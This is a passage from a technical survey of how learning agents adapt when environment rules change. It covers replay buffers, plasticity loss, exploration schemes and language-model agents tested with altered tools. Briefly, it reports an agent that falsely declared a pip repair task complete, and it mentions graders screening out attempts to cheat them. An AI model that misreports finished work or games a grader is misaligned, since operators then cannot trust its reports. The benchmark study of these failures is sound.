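Language models can write rules without a fixed list of fact types. In *Memento 3* (2026), a language model with frozen weights keeps a rulebook in ordinary language. When an observation contradicts a rule, the model revises the rulebook, turns it into program code, and checks the code against its record of past interactions. In one example, it changes its hypothesis from a badge being mirrored to the badge rotating clockwise.

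This check works well when the world's rules are fixed. After a rule change, though, a correct new rule would contradict the older records, so the agent would have to work out which records to ignore.

In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep such a rulebook correct. They built a business database with 25 hidden rules, such as one that recalculates an order line's total when its quantity changes. They then modified one rule, added another, and removed a third without announcing the changes. Three language models each experimented with the database and maintained a list of rules.

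All three corrected the modified rule and found the added one, but none deleted the removed one. They had all edited the fields that used to trigger it, seen that nothing happened, and read the database's list of active rules, which no longer included it. Mishra and colleagues explain that a modified or added rule produces a value the model must account for, whereas a removed rule produces nothing, and no step in the procedure checked whether an expected effect was missing. WorldCloner does make this check, which is how it detects that a door has stayed shut.

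The same study compared repairing the list with rebuilding it from scratch. Mishra and colleagues scored each model's predictions by their overlap with the true effects, with 100 as a perfect match. After the addition, repaired lists scored 8 to 28 points higher than lists rebuilt with the same number of actions. After the removal, repaired lists scored 3 to 10 points lower, because a rebuilt list can't contain a rule that no longer exists.

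### Stale data in a neural world model

A neural world model learns from its replay buffer and has no individual rule to delete. After a rule change, the old transitions in the buffer contradict the new ones. Suppose the corridor agent's buffer holds 900 moves in A from before change 1. After another 100 moves under the new rules, a model trained on all of them would predict a success rate of 86%. The agent switches to B when the prediction falls to 60%, which would take a total of 2,700 moves under the new rules.

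Discarding the old data fixes this but leaves less to learn from. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the trade-off with a simple estimate. Suppose an agent has n_o old observations and n_f new ones of some quantity that has changed by M, each with noise variance σ². The best weight for the old average is

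β* = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f).

Old data is still useful after a small change, even though it is slightly wrong. With 1,000 old moves, 20 new ones and a noise variance of 0.1, the old data should get a weight of 66% if the success rate changed by 0.05, but 3% if it changed by 0.4.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged walker that learns with DreamerV3. They changed the walker's motors after 40,000 frames and measured its average return over the next 90,000. One version of the agent sampled from its full history, another used only the newest 10,000 transitions, and a third used a method called WMAR to keep a diverse sample of past experience. Each figure is an average of five runs.

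| Change | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Diverse sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors drop to half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor stops working | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half strength comes and goes | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Using only recent data helped after a large permanent change, but it hurt when the old conditions kept coming back, and it lowered the return by 201 points when nothing changed. The size of the change also mattered. With the motors at 50% of normal strength, dropping the old data raised the return by 68 points in a second set of runs, but at 60% dropping it lowered the return by 154 points. The diverse sample did at least as well as recent data in every row, so an agent doesn't have to choose between keeping all its data and keeping only the new data.

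Clearing the buffer once, at the moment of the change, worked better than keeping a permanent window. After the drop to half strength, it gave a return of 425, compared with 288 for the window and 220 for the full history. This favours an agent that clears its buffer only when it detects a change, although detection was in effect perfect in this experiment. When the old conditions kept returning, clearing once scored 175 points lower than keeping the full history.

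On a second simulated robot, recent data again helped after damage and hurt when conditions alternated. With a different learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, recent data still hurt when conditions alternated, but the benefit after damage was only 8 points, with a standard error of 15.

Yang and colleagues also tried to automate the choice, using the motors' measured responses. Their detector found the drop to half strength one episode after it happened in all five runs, but their selector chose the better way to handle the buffer in only three of them. It chose correctly in 19 of 24 recorded runs. The selector also analysed each run after the run had finished, so an agent couldn't yet use it while acting.

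### Changing one region and testing the rest

All of these strategies sort data by age or variety rather than by where the change happened. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test measures whether an agent can use a change in one place to revise its plans everywhere else. Neuroscientists use similar tests to find out whether an animal plans with an internal model.

In the version from *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022), an environment has two goals. Reaching the first earns 4 points and reaching the second earns 2, so from most places the agent should head for the first. Then the first goal's reward drops to 1 without warning. After that, the agent trains only in a small zone around the first goal and can't leave that zone. Every so often, the experimenters freeze its learning and test it from starting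 points all over the environment. To pass, it has to learn the new reward, remember the second goal, and change its route in places it hasn't visited since the change. In the corridor example, the agent would practise only in A after change 1 and then have to choose B at the entrance.

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced the test and found that MuZero, a planning agent that excels at Atari games, did better than an agent without a model but fell well short of ideal behaviour.

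Wan and colleagues showed that an agent can fail because of how it plans as well as because of its model. They compared three simple agents that store a separate value for every state, so forgetting wasn't an issue. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one passed. It updated the values of randomly chosen states as it planned, so information about the first goal spread across the whole environment. Another updated only the value of the state it was in, so it never revised its plans outside the zone. The third predicted two steps ahead based on how it had behaved before the change.

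Wan and colleagues tested two neural agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, and both failed to adapt. When DreamerV2 kept all its data, it overestimated the first goal's new reward. The researchers then cleared the buffer at the moment of the change and refilled it with random behaviour under the new conditions. This time DreamerV2 predicted the first goal's reward correctly but got the rest of the environment wrong, because it had no data left from outside the zone. Even detecting the change perfectly doesn't help if the agent then discards all its earlier data.

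### Forgetting only nearby data

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposes removing old data only from the places where new data arrives. Early in training, the agent moves at random, and a network learns to give similar codes to states that are one action apart. Later, whenever the agent records a transition, it looks up all stored transitions with similar codes. If there are already enough of them, it deletes the oldest and adds the new one.

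In the corridor, each new move in A would replace an old move in A and leave the data from B unchanged. This amounts to a separate sliding window for each place, so the agent doesn't need an alarm.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler neural agent all passed the LoCA test. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 for the first goal, but predicted about 2.5 when it used a large ordinary buffer. With a small ordinary buffer, the agent also predicted the first goal's reward correctly, but it forgot the second goal. In one task, the local buffer held about 30,000 transitions, while the agent still failed with the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million.

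Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in environments that were easy to explore. If the dynamics change, the distances between states can change too, but the network that measures them stays fixed after early training. Local forgetting also requires the change to be local. If the agent's motor weakens everywhere, the buffer will keep stale data from every place the agent hasn't revisited.

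*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes an agent that explicitly locates the error in its model. The agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own reward predictor. When a reward doesn't match the prediction, the agent finds the state's group, clears that group's data and retrains only that predictor. On the LoCA tests, it adapted much faster than local forgetting did.

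The grouping suits these tests unusually well, since each goal has its own reward and the agent always formed three groups, one for each goal and one for everywhere else. Alver and colleagues also tried noisy rewards and a version in which the zone around the first goal became slippery, with similar results. But the efficient version of their method keeps the part of the model that predicts movement frozen after a change. This version probably passed the slippery test because slipping near the first goal doesn't affect which goal is better from elsewhere. A change that blocked the way to the second goal would be a harder test.

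### Choosing between symbolic and neural repair

Symbolic repair is very fast when the rules can express the change. One failed attempt with the yellow key is enough to correct WorldCloner's model, while a neural model has to outweigh or discard thousands of old transitions. The corrected rule is also easy for a person to read and check.

But the vocabulary limits which rules can be expressed, even when a language model writes them. Mishra and colleagues' agents used a format that linked one trigger to one effect, and five of the 25 rules in their database didn't fit it. Three of the five took effect only when someone created a record, and two changed a different record from the one the agent had edited. WorldCloner gets the type, colour and position of every object directly from the simulator. A robot with a camera would first have to extract these facts from images, and any mistakes would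 look like broken rules.

Neural models can learn from images and continuous movement, so they can represent many more kinds of change. The methods that update them quickly are narrower because they make assumptions about where a change will occur, such as within a neighbourhood or a group of states with similar rewards.

It is also unclear how much real experience symbolic repair saves. WorldCloner had the simulator's description of every object, yet it needed almost the same number of real steps as DreamerV2 when the lava became deadly, and more after the key change. Symbolic repair is the natural first choice for a board game or a business database, which already stores its state as named facts, but a neural model with a carefully managed buffer is more practical for a walking robot.

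## Relearning the policy without losing the old one

Correcting a world model doesn't change the policy until the agent trains or plans again, so WorldCloner could fix its rules quickly and still recover slowly. An agent without a world model can adapt only its policy. Once it has confirmed a change, it has six main options and can combine several of them.

| Response | What the agent keeps | Main risk |
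|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Everything | It rarely tries the actions that are now best |
| Explore more | Everything | It earns less while exploring, and gains nothing if the alarm was false |
| Raise the learning rate | Its policy, as a starting point | Noise can overwrite accurate values |
| Reset part of the network | The remaining weights | It may lose useful skills |
| Start afresh | At most its stored data | It has to relearn everything that hasn't changed |
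| Recall a stored policy | A complete earlier policy | No stored policy may fit the new rules |

### Why a trained policy stays put

Suppose the corridor agent chooses B with probability p, and training adjusts p through a single number θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After change 1, a trip takes 20 moves through A and 16.7 through B, so the average return is −20 + 3.3p. The size of each update to θ depends on the gradient of that return, which is

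3.3 × p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.83. An agent that has mastered the original rules might have p = 0.001, where the gradient is 0.0033, or 250 times smaller. It enters B about once in 1,000 trips, so it rarely gets evidence that B is now better. If the agent first raised p to 0.1, it would reach p = 0.5 in about 1/76 as many updates.

An agent that stores values instead of probabilities can get stuck for a related reason. If it last visited B early in training, when it often wandered, it may still estimate that B takes 25 moves. It will then stay in A even after it learns that A takes 20.

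Both agents need to explore more after the change. Because constant exploration reduces reward, an agent can use an alarm to reserve exploration for when it is likely to help.

### Tying exploration and learning rate to an alarm

De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, built such an agent, called MORPHIN. It uses Q-learning with a table that holds one estimated return for each state and action. A Page-Hinkley test monitors the total reward of each episode. The agent takes a random action with probability

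ε = ε_min + (1 − ε_min)e^(−dn),

where n is the number of episodes since the last alarm and d sets how fast exploration fades. An alarm resets n to zero, so at first every action is random.

The size of the temporal-difference error, |TD|, sets the learning rate separately at each step:

α* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + e^(−(|TD| − k))).

De la Rosa and colleagues used k = 5. With that value and made-up limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the learning rate is 0.105 when the error is zero, 0.5 when it is 5, and 0.895 when it is 10. The right k depends on the scale of the rewards. In the corridor, a failed move gives an error of size 1, which would raise the rate only to 0.114.

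De la Rosa and colleagues tested MORPHIN on a 9-by-9 grid in which a goal worth 100 points jumped between opposite corners every 300 episodes. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, which had a fixed learning rate and exploration that decayed only once. Over 1,000 runs, MORPHIN took an average of 136, 175 and 168 episodes to converge after the first three jumps. Ordinary Q-learning took 256 after the first and didn't converge after the next two. In total, ordinary Q-learning used about 40,700 steps, 1.7 times MORPHIN's roughly 23,300.

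This baseline is easy to beat because it has almost stopped exploring by the time the goal moves. The comparison shows that exploring again helps, but it doesn't separate exploration's effect from the learning rate's.

The results also cast doubt on how much MORPHIN benefits from earlier learning. It never clears its table, and de la Rosa and colleagues report that the table kept high values for both goals. But when the second jump returned the goal to a corner the agent had already learned, the agent took longer to converge than it had after the first jump. A single table also can't hold the right values for both sets of rules. In the corridor, the entry for choosing A should be −11.1 under the original rules and −20 after change 1.

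MORPHIN can also add a new action to its table, with initial values of zero, and explore again to learn when to use it. In a second grid test, it learned to use a new "jump" action, while ordinary Q-learning mostly kept to its old route. The agent is told about the new action, so this test doesn't involve detecting a hidden change.

In a traffic-light simulation, MORPHIN detected heavier traffic at episode 3,000 and recovered quickly. It missed a drop in traffic at episode 8,000 because the new rewards fell within the range it had already seen. Missing the change did little visible harm, since both agents' scores improved in the lighter traffic, but it also meant that nothing triggered MORPHIN to look for a better policy.

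False alarms could be expensive, because an agent that moves at random gets through a corridor very slowly.

### Pushing the policy away from its old behaviour

Random exploration does not use the agent's information about which behaviour has just stopped working well. *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents BADA, a method that uses this information to guide exploration. A network converts each sequence of states, actions and rewards into a point in a "behaviour space". BADA compares the points from successive rounds of training using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other.

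To decide whether a distance is large enough for an alarm, BADA pools the two sets, then repeatedly splits them at random and measures the distance again. If few of the random splits give a distance as large as the original, it declares a change. The designer chooses a significance level but doesn't have to set a distance threshold for each environment.

After an alarm, the policy trains to maximise

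expected reward − W(current, last round) + δW(current, before the change),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. The middle term keeps each update small, which makes learning stable but also makes the policy slow to leave its old optimum. The last term rewards it for leaving. Its strength, δ, is the distance BADA measured at the change point, so a bigger change gives a bigger push.

Liu and colleagues tested BADA in four scenarios of ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game that the agent plays from images. They changed the lighting and wall textures, the look of the medical kits, the number of enemies, or the shape of the map. The baselines were PPO, the related algorithm TRPO, BGPG, and CRL-Unsup, which detects changes from rewards and tries to protect old knowledge. BGPG is the most informative baseline because it uses the same objective as BADA without the push. BADA's reward rose fastest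 after the changes.

BADA also beat restarting from scratch when both methods were given the change points. But the paper shows rewards only as curves, so these advantages are hard to quantify exactly.

Liu and colleagues report BADA's detection performance as an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected. A perfect score is 1. BADA scored between 0.78 and 0.95 in the four scenarios and had the highest score in each. Its score fell from 0.89 with two changes to 0.56 with nine. They explain that when changes are frequent, the policy may not settle between them, which leaves no stable behaviour to compare against or move away from.

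Pushing the policy away from the old optimum helps only if the new optimum lies elsewhere. If the success rate in corridor A fell from 0.9 to 0.8, A would still be the better corridor, and the push would lower the reward. Liu and colleagues found that too strong a push lowered the average reward. Surprisingly, BADA helped even when mainly the lighting and textures changed, though the old actions were presumably still good.

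### Which kinds of exploration help

Balloch compared plain PPO with ten versions that each add an exploration method. NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights. RE3 rewards the agent for visiting a wide variety of states. DIAYN combines randomness with a reward for diverse behaviour, and ICM rewards the agent when it mispredicts the effects of its own actions. The table shows the average number of steps, in millions, that the agents took to reach 95% of their best score after a change.

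| Change | Plain PPO | NoisyNets | RE3 | DIAYN | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2.56 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 3.65 | 7.58 |
| Safe walls become deadly lava | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| A walking robot's thigh gets longer | 3.40 | 1.69 | 4.32 | 1.66 | 4.18 |

Noise worked best on the walking robot, probably because the new optimal movements were close to the old ones, so small random variations could find them. Variety also helped when the key changed, which required a different sequence of actions. ICM did worse than plain PPO on all four changes. Balloch suggests that ICM neglects changes that the agent's actions didn't cause.

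The averages include only runs that converged both before and after the change. Results varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. When safe lava became deadly, for example, plain PPO averaged 2.56 million steps with a spread of 2.09 million.

The same measure is misleading for the fifth change, which made deadly lava safe. Six versions all averaged 20,500 steps with no spread, including ICM, which often failed to find the new route. An agent that keeps to the old route probably counts as having converged immediately, because its score never drops.

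### Which past experience to learn from

An agent with a replay buffer must also choose which transitions to train on after a change. Balloch's method, dual objective priority sampling (DOPS), gives different data to different parts of the DreamerV3 agent:

1. The world model gets 80% of its data from Curious Replay, an existing method that favours transitions the agent has rarely trained on or predicts badly. The other 20% is a uniform sample.
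2. The agent imagines what would follow from these transitions. The critic, which estimates returns, trains on the imagined sequences with the largest temporal-difference errors.
3. The actor, which chooses actions, trains on the sequences with the smallest errors, since a critic that is badly wrong would point it in the wrong direction.
4. The critic and the actor each use two thirds of the sequences, so their data overlap. With completely separate data, the actor might visit states where the critic's estimates were unreliable.

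Balloch tested DOPS on a simulated walker whose thigh length changed from 0.175 to 0.3 metres or the reverse, with five runs per method. When the thigh got shorter, DOPS adapted roughly 1.5 times as fast as uniform sampling, but only about as fast as Curious Replay alone, though DOPS's results varied less between runs. Most of the benefit after a change therefore seems to come from favouring new and badly predicted data. DOPS had a clearer advantage over Curious Replay during the original training, when it needed about half as many steps. Balloch also lists grid-world and four-legged-robot tests, but presents detailed results only for the walker.

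### When the network stops learning well

Better exploration and better data are of little use if the network can no longer learn from them. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear model, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder.

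Dohare and colleagues then trained PPO to control a simulated ant and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each one. With the friction held constant, its score rose for about 3 million steps before collapsing, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Long training can therefore damage an agent even when the rules stay the same. They caution that reinforcement learning results are less definitive than those for image classification, because an agent that learns badly also collects worse data.

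Three changes inside the networks accompanied the loss:

- **Dead units.** Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every example, its gradient is zero, so training can't change its incoming weights.
- **Growing weights.** Large weights can make the error change steeply in some directions and barely at all in others, which slows gradient descent.
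- **Falling rank.** The units come to duplicate one another. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where the pᵢ are the shares of a layer's output that lie along independent directions. Four equal shares give a rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 1.2.

These three correlates don't fully explain the loss. Dropout, a standard technique that switches units off at random, made it worse without noticeably worsening any of them.

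Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but occasionally replaces units. The algorithm keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It periodically gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes. New units are exempt from replacement until they have had time to become useful. In one image test, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

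With this method and a small penalty on large weights, the ant lost little or no plasticity. The penalty alone also helped a lot, but it kept the weights too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour. Adam, the usual optimiser in deep reinforcement learning, made the loss of plasticity worse at its standard settings.

### What causes the loss, and how much it matters

Later researchers disagree about the causes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that dead units, growing weights and falling rank don't always occur together. It also describes primacy bias, in which an agent overfits to its earliest experience because those transitions stay in the replay buffer longest. In a 2022 experiment by Nikishin and colleagues, 100 early steps of excessive training harmed an agent for hundreds of thousands of steps.

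*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to identify two mechanisms that cause plasticity loss and offers a remedy called Sample Weight Decay. Six months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the causes were still not clearly identified. They found that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. If that holds up, a designer who changes exploration after an alarm may also change how well the network can learn.

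In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) argue that standard tests exaggerate plasticity loss because their tasks change abruptly. In four image and text problems, they found much less plasticity loss when one task blended gradually into the next. An abrupt change can leave the weights in a poor region that gradient descent doesn't escape, whereas after a small change the old solution is still close to a good one.

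This is a fair objection to treating the tests as typical of the real world, but it is little help to an agent whose rules change suddenly. Liu and Mou suggest that such an agent could make the transition gradual by mixing old and new data and slowly reducing the share of old data. However, it would keep learning from outdated experience during the transition. Gradual change also doesn't fully prevent loss of plasticity, which Dohare and colleagues found in a small prediction problem whose inputs changed slowly.

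Slow relearning can also have other causes. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but in the noisiest and hardest settings the main problem was unstable temporal-difference learning. Combining resets with layer normalization, another common remedy, worked less well than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

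A designer can test for lost plasticity by training a fresh network under the new rules. If the fresh network overtakes the old one after the same amount of experience, a reset is probably worthwhile. A reset may not be worthwhile after a single rule change and moderate training, since Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. A reset agent that trains on its old replay buffer may relearn the old rules.

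### Keeping the old policy for later

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when an agent learns new rules and can no longer perform well under the old ones. It differs from plasticity loss, which keeps the agent from learning the new rules well. The corridor agent might learn to use B perfectly after change 1 but forget how to walk through A, because the two skills share weights. This matters only if A becomes useful again.

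Some remedies for lost plasticity can make forgetting worse. A full reset erases the old policy. Continual backpropagation is less drastic, but it selects units to replace based on their recent usefulness. While the agent stays in B, the algorithm might replace a unit that matters only in A.

One way to retain old behaviour is replay, in which the agent keeps training on some old transitions. Another is regularization, which penalises changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method CRL-Unsup uses, adds a penalty of the form

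λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is a weight's old value and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on it.

Both methods assume that old and new knowledge can coexist. They work well if the agent has to remember B while it learns about A. They work badly if the same situation now calls for a different answer. Suppose θ is the predicted length of a trip through A, which was 11.1 and is now 20. If the agent minimises (θ − 20)² + λ(θ − 11.1)², it settles on

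θ = (20 + 11.1λ) / (1 + λ).

For any λ above 0.6, this is below 16.7, so the agent stays in A no matter how long it trains. Replay causes the same problem if too much of the data on A is stale.

The ViZDoom results are consistent with this, since CRL-Unsup did worse than BADA even when both were given the change points. The two methods differ in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that retention caused the difference. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that remembering earlier tasks may not help if those tasks never return.

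An agent can learn a new policy without overwriting the old one by storing a separate policy for each set of rules, as MBCD does with neural networks and Context Q-learning does with tables. But the agent then needs more memory and a reliable way to tell which rules hold. It may also have to learn the same skill several times, unless each new policy starts as a copy of an old one.

NAPPING, a method from Xue's *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments* (2024), stores less. It leaves the trained policy alone and learns different actions only for the regions of the state space where that policy now fails. After change 1, the corridor agent would need just one correction, at the entrance, and could drop it if the old rules came back. Xue tested NAPPING on two control tasks, a road-crossing task and the game Angry Birds, and reports that it adapted within a few episodes. In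 all but Angry Birds, Xue compared it with agents that kept learning online or fine-tuned their policies. But because NAPPING makes corrections only where the old policy fails, change 2 would not trigger any.

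## Language-model agents when a tool or setting changes without notice

A language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed when the rules change. The model reads the task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far, then writes its next command. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the command and adds the output to the record. The agent can learn about the new rules only from this text, as with in-context reinforcement learning.

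An agent can fail to notice a change, fail to work out what changed, or fail to act differently. Suppose its task is to count the log lines that contain the word ERROR. The log files are now in UTF-16, a text encoding that puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. An agent that hasn't noticed the problem reports zero errors. An agent that suspects a problem but hasn't diagnosed it may try other search terms. An agent that has diagnosed it still has to decode the files and search again.

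This task comes from *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). In one run, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the bytes, decoded the files and got the counts right. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 flagged the zero counts as suspicious and repeated the search, but still reported that the words were absent.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh and colleagues generate such tasks with a system called AGNI (assumption-guided novelty injection). Each task consists of an instruction, a computer environment that the agent controls through a terminal, and a grader that checks the result. AGNI changes only the environment:

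1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads those attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, for instance that a folder is writable or that a command behaves as usual.
3. It proposes changes that would break one assumption. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do, or how the environment responds.
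4. It builds the changed environment and writes an adapted solution. The adapted solution has to pass the grader, and the original solution has to fail.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds, every success involves a real adaptation, and no attempt tries to cheat the grader.

Step 4 removes both harmless changes and impossible tasks. The agent under test gets the original instruction, which doesn't mention the change.

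The tasks come from three collections. ET-eval has 140 pairs of original and changed tasks, TB-Lite has 118, and TB-2 has 87. Seven models attempted each version five times. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, before and after the change.

| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
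| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

A model's skill on the original tasks does not reliably predict how well it adapts. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini started 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and finished 12 points behind. The average drop was smaller on TB-2, partly because scores there started lower. As a share of the original score, the drop was 29% on TB-2 and 37% on ET-eval.

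These drops measure the effect of changes that break the original solution, because AGNI discards all others. They don't predict how often an ordinary software update will break an agent. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility.

The changes are also in place before the run starts, so the agent has no record of the old rules to compare with the new ones. Its general knowledge of how computers usually behave is what is out of date. AGNI tests whether an agent can recover from a wrong assumption, but not whether it notices a change during a session.

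### Noticing is often not the problem

Singh and colleagues also ran the ET-eval tasks with a description of the change added to the instruction, but no advice on what to do about it. This recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across the models.

The description tells the agent both that something has changed and exactly what is wrong, so the agent doesn't have to notice the change or diagnose it. Comparing runs with and without the description therefore can't show whether agents mostly fail to notice changes or fail to diagnose them. To separate these failures, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs in which the agents weren't told.

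| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was wrong | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised problems equally often, but Grok-4.20 often did not progress beyond recognising them. It repeated a failed approach in 41% of its runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. When it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it revised without one. Some of that difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

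In one run, a GPT-OSS-120B agent had to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages. AGNI had added a setting that stopped pip from searching for packages. The agent restored pip but still couldn't install anything. It wrongly attributed the failure to the Python version, didn't check the settings, and reported that the task was complete.

More reasoning sometimes helps. On the changed ET-eval tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 41.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, succeeding 74.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% at high effort.

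### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 unchanged terminal tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original ET-eval tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones. The training therefore improved the agent on both sets of tasks but widened the gap between them.

Replacing half of the training tasks with AGNI's changed versions raised success on new changed tasks from 11.1% to 27.6%, while success on the original tasks barely changed, at 56.2%. This resembles domain randomization, except that a language model chooses the variants by looking for assumptions to break. Training on both versions of the same 4,000 tasks gave slightly better results, with 29.5% success on changed tasks and 59.8% on the originals.

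Asking the model to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying also helped, and a model trained with these labels succeeded on 37.9% of changed tasks. Rewarding the labels directly gave little or no further benefit. With one such reward, the model followed a failure with a diagnosis or revision 88% of the time, up from 32%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%.

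The training and test tasks were different, but the same pipeline generated the changes in both. The model may therefore have partly learned the kinds of breaking changes GPT-5.5 tends to make. On TB-Lite, whose original tasks come from another source, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%, even with the paired training data.

GPT-5.5's roles in the benchmark also complicate the comparison between models. AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve at least once in both versions, which favours GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 judged its own runs. The effect evidently wasn't overwhelming, since Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched its score on the changed ET-eval tasks. The changes also affected how the other models worked, because they used the altered part of the environment in at least 90% of their runs.

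Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using language models to build and judge the tests may introduce biases that their checks can't remove. They also say their results don't show how agents cope with several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use.

### When the working tools change mid-session

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) changes the rules during a session, an idea borrowed from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for people. The agent receives up to 90 requests in a row, such as finding a time for a meeting. It has three groups of five tools that do the same job under different names, but only one group works at a time. A call to either of the other groups returns only a failure message.

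Group A works for the first 15 requests, and then group B works instead. After request 40, Ye saves the session and continues it in three versions. A works again in the first, B keeps working in the second, and C works for the first time in the third. After request 65, Ye makes another three-way split in each of the two versions where the working group changed.

The control is the version in which B keeps working. It shares its whole history with the other two versions, so comparing it with them isolates the effect of the latest change. Ye ran this branching schedule 16 times for each of four models.

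Set-shifting accuracy, Φ, multiplies the agent's results from each period after the first change point:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × …,

where s is the share of calls to the three groups that went to the one that was working. An agent that always used the working group would score 1. An agent that called one working tool and one broken tool for every request would have s = 0.5 in each period, so it would score 0.25 after two periods and 0.125 after three. It would still complete every request, provided it did the rest of the job properly.

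GPT-5.5 behaves much like this second agent. The table compares the control with the version in which C takes over.

| Model | Φ, B keeps working | Φ, C takes over | Requests completed, B keeps working | Requests completed, C takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.38 | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.15 | 80% | 39% |

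The latest change can't explain GPT-5.5's score of 0.28 in the control, where nothing had changed. The score was low because only about half of GPT-5.5's calls went to the working group. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored much higher in both versions but completed fewer requests. Completion is the more useful measure for an operator who mainly wants the work done, though redundant calls take time and can run into usage limits.

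When C took over, completion fell by 11 points for GPT-5.5 and by 41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.5 completed every request in the control, where A started working again instead, so its drop was due to the change to C.

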